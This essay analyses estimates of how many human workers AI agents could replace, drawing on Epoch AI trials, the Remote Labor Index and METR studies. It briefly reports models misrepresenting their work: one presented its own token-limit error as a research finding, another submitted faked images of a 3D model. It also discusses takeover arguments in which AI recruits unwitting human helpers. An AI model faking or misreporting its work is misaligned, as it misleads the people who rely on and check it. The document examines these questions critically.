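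In October, as Stewart describes, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over. In every case, Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

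The mistakes show why the missing 35% matters. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A person who read only the summary could have published a false result.

The success rate p in the counting formula is therefore zero for these tasks, not 65%. The invented company has no workers for two-hour tasks like these, rather than the 3,250 it would have at 65%, although its agents' drafts may still save the staff some time. The trial understates what the agents can do at Epoch AI, because Hong and colleagues removed a task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete, which was making basic charts. The model made acceptable ones in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

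*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch AI's second round, published in November. Again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. As with METR's human times, the result depends on whether the analyst compares agents with contractors or established staff. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so they would make poor checkers.

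### The Remote Labor Index

The broadest test of paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025. It consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Human reviewers compare each agent's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

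At launch, the best agent had 2.5% of its projects accepted. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, gives results for three newer models. The last column of the table divides each model's spending limit per project by its automation rate, which gives the maximum cost per accepted project.

| Model | Automation rate | Spending limit per project | Maximum cost per accepted project |
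|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $150 | $932 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $602 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $794 |

The freelancers' projects were worth about $600 each on average. If the agents had used their whole budgets, they would have had no cost advantage over the freelancers, even before the cost of checking. The agents probably spent less than the limit on many projects, so their cost relative to the freelancers' is likely lower.

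Reviewers assessed Fable 5 on 218 of the 240 projects, because American export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%. Part of its lead may come from its larger budget. The new harness also helped by having a second agent inspect each result as a demanding client would and send it back for changes.

A time horizon measured on software tasks can overstate how well a model does freelance projects. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, close to the median length of the freelance projects, but it passed 4.17% of those projects in Anthropic's Cowork harness. An analyst who took a 50% success rate from METR's curve would have overestimated the number of AI freelancers by a factor of 12. The projects much longer than the median explain little of the difference, because how long a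 project took humans did not predict whether agents would fail it.

CAIS also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI ones. These ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. Judging a project can require opening its files in professional software and using that software well, which is also difficult for agents. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model itself. Any count that relies on AI graders, including one based on OpenAI's September figures for successful tasks, could be too high for the same reason.

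These numbers will probably change quickly, since the best automation rate in the index rose more than sixfold in under nine months and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Fable 5. Most clients would still have rejected more than four in five of Fable 5's projects, so a count of freelancers in July should have included only the projects the model could finish.

### Adding hours of different work

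METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields, but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon in software and a 6-minute horizon in another field, and that its success rate falls with task length along the same slope as GPT-5's in both. It would succeed on 87% of one-hour tasks in software and 13% in the other field. On eight-hour tasks, the rates would be 54% and 3%. Even if an attempt used the same compute in both fields, the chips that do the work of 1,000 people on eight-hour software tasks would do the work of only about 50 in the other field.

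Agents' skills also vary within a single job. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports a similar spread on 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research. Each task comes with a working program, and the score is how much the agent closes the gap between that program's result and a perfect one. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. The scores can't be converted into a number of workers, because few researchers would reach a perfect score either.

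If a job mixes several kinds of task, the analyst can't simply average the counts for each. Let wᵢ be the share of the job's hours that go to tasks of type i, and uᵢ the compute an agent uses per hour of completed human work on them, which is c / (p × h). The number of people whose whole job the chips could do is

N = C / (H × Σ wᵢuᵢ)

Suppose the invented company's agents use 0.3125 chip-hours per human hour on debugging, which gives 4,000 workers, and ten times as much on design, which gives 400. For a job that is half debugging and half design, the two counts average 2,200, but the formula gives 727 because design uses most of the compute. If the agents never succeed at design, uᵢ is infinite for half the job and N is zero. The company can still do 4,000 workers' worth of debugging, but the extra debugging doesn't get the design work done.

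Hourly pay also varies with the kind of work. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index come to about $21 an hour, while METR priced its software tasks at $143.61 an hour. A count in hours gives both kinds of work equal weight, although employers pay about seven times as much for the software work. An analyst interested in economic effects could weight each hour by its pay, but this would value the work at today's wages, which would fall if AI made that work abundant.

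### The part of the job that still needs people

When agents can do part of a job, people can do the rest, and their time becomes the limit. Suppose each unit of output takes one hour of a person's time, and agents take over a share s of that hour. The person still spends 1 − s hours on each unit, and can therefore produce at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as much as before. If agents do 80% of the work, output rises at most fivefold, however many AI workers are available. Computer scientists know the same rule as Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it must run in sequence.

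The rule also limits how many AI workers a company can use. For every hour people spend on their share of the job, agents can do s / (1 − s) hours of theirs before running out of work.

| Share of hours automated | Maximum increase in output | AI workers that one person can keep busy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 |
| 80% | 5-fold | 4 |
| 90% | 10-fold | 9 |
| 95% | 20-fold | 19 |
| 99% | 100-fold | 99 |

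The leading AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people. If agents could do 80% of those people's work, the companies could use 40,000 of the 7 million AI workers in Epoch AI's count. They could use all 7 million with the same staff only if agents did about 99.9% of the hours.

Having people check the agents' work lowers the ceiling further. In OpenAI's GDPval study, reviewing a result took 27% as long as doing the task. If people had to review everything the agents did at that rate, automating 80% of the work would raise output only 2.4-fold.

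The ceiling holds only if the remaining work takes people as long as before and each unit of output still needs the same amount of it. Both conditions can fail. In METR's pilot study, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with an older model. A similar speed-up on the remaining 20% would raise the ceiling from fivefold to ninefold. However, the pilot covered a single optimisation task, and planning or negotiation may not speed up as much. A team may also find ways to use less human work per unit of output. For example, if experiments come to take almost no resources, a researcher can run fifty of them instead of thinking hard about which five to choose.

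*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by a small METR team, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the team includes other companies' models. Outsiders can check little of this, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

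If agents had taken over half of the researchers' hours, the rule would allow research to go at most twice as fast. Adding several capable colleagues for each researcher would speed it up far more, if research sped up in proportion to staff. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is compatible with a ceiling because the ceiling rises as agents take on more of the work. But for a fivefold speedup, agents would have to take over 80% of the hours, and the hours still done by researchers probably include those that depend most on judgment.

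### As coverage widens

Epoch AI defends its count by arguing that it becomes more meaningful as AI learns to do more of the tasks in the economy. The formula for the ceiling supports this. Increasing coverage from 50% to 60% raises the maximum output from 2 to 2.5 times, while increasing coverage from 89% to 99% raises it from about 9 to 100 times. Once agents can do the whole job, the ceiling disappears and 5.1 million human-equivalent workers could do what 5.1 million people do, if the compute per hour of work stays the same. The count could therefore change quite suddenly from a poor guide to a good one. Epoch AI adds that millions of AI workers could share what they learn on the job, and so quickly gain the skills they lack.

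At that point, Epoch AI argues, the count would be a lower bound on AI's economic impact, because AI would also do things that no person could. The formula leaves out such work because it has no human task time. If an agent read every contract a large company had ever signed and remembered them all while drafting a new one, the formula would count only the drafting. The argument holds only when coverage is wide. As long as agents can do only part of most jobs, the count can far exceed the number of people they could replace, even if they also do some things that people can't.

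The counted tasks already cover enough of the work for some businesses. A company that sells a single kind of task, such as fixing small software faults or making basic charts, doesn't need anyone to turn the results into a larger project. If its customers accept the work, its agents replace the number of people given by the count, up to the number needed to do all the tasks customers want.

### What the count can support in arguments from numbers

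Karnofsky's several hundred million copies and Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses are meant to show that AI systems could prevail over people by force of numbers. Both assume systems that can do everything a capable person can. The task-based counts describe systems that can't, so the figure of 5.1 million can't serve as a population size in these arguments. To overpower a government, AI workers would have to raise money, win people over, obtain and maintain equipment, and keep a plan going for months while others tried to stop it. Completing thousands of separate two-hour tasks would not make up for failing at one of these.

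AI systems could try to get people to do the parts they can't. If agents could do 80% of a project's hours of work, 5.1 million AI workers would need about 1.3 million human helpers to stay fully occupied. At 99%, they would need about 52,000, many of whom might not know what they were contributing to. The implied danger therefore depends much more on the share of the work AI can do than on whether the chips can run 2 million AI workers or 20 million.

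Some harmful work consists mostly of separate tasks rather than whole projects. In a campaign that searches thousands of computer networks for known weaknesses, for example, each success is useful to the attacker by itself. Agents are also relatively good at cybersecurity. A task-based count can show how much more of this work an attacker could do with a given stock of chips, provided the success rates were measured on defended networks.

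For the larger arguments, an analyst would need to know the compute per attempt and success rate of agents on projects that last months and combine many kinds of work. Researchers can measure these only once agents begin to finish such projects. Until then, a figure like Karnofsky's depends on an assumption about how much computing a human-level system would need, and the compute that today's agents use on software tasks is weak evidence about that.
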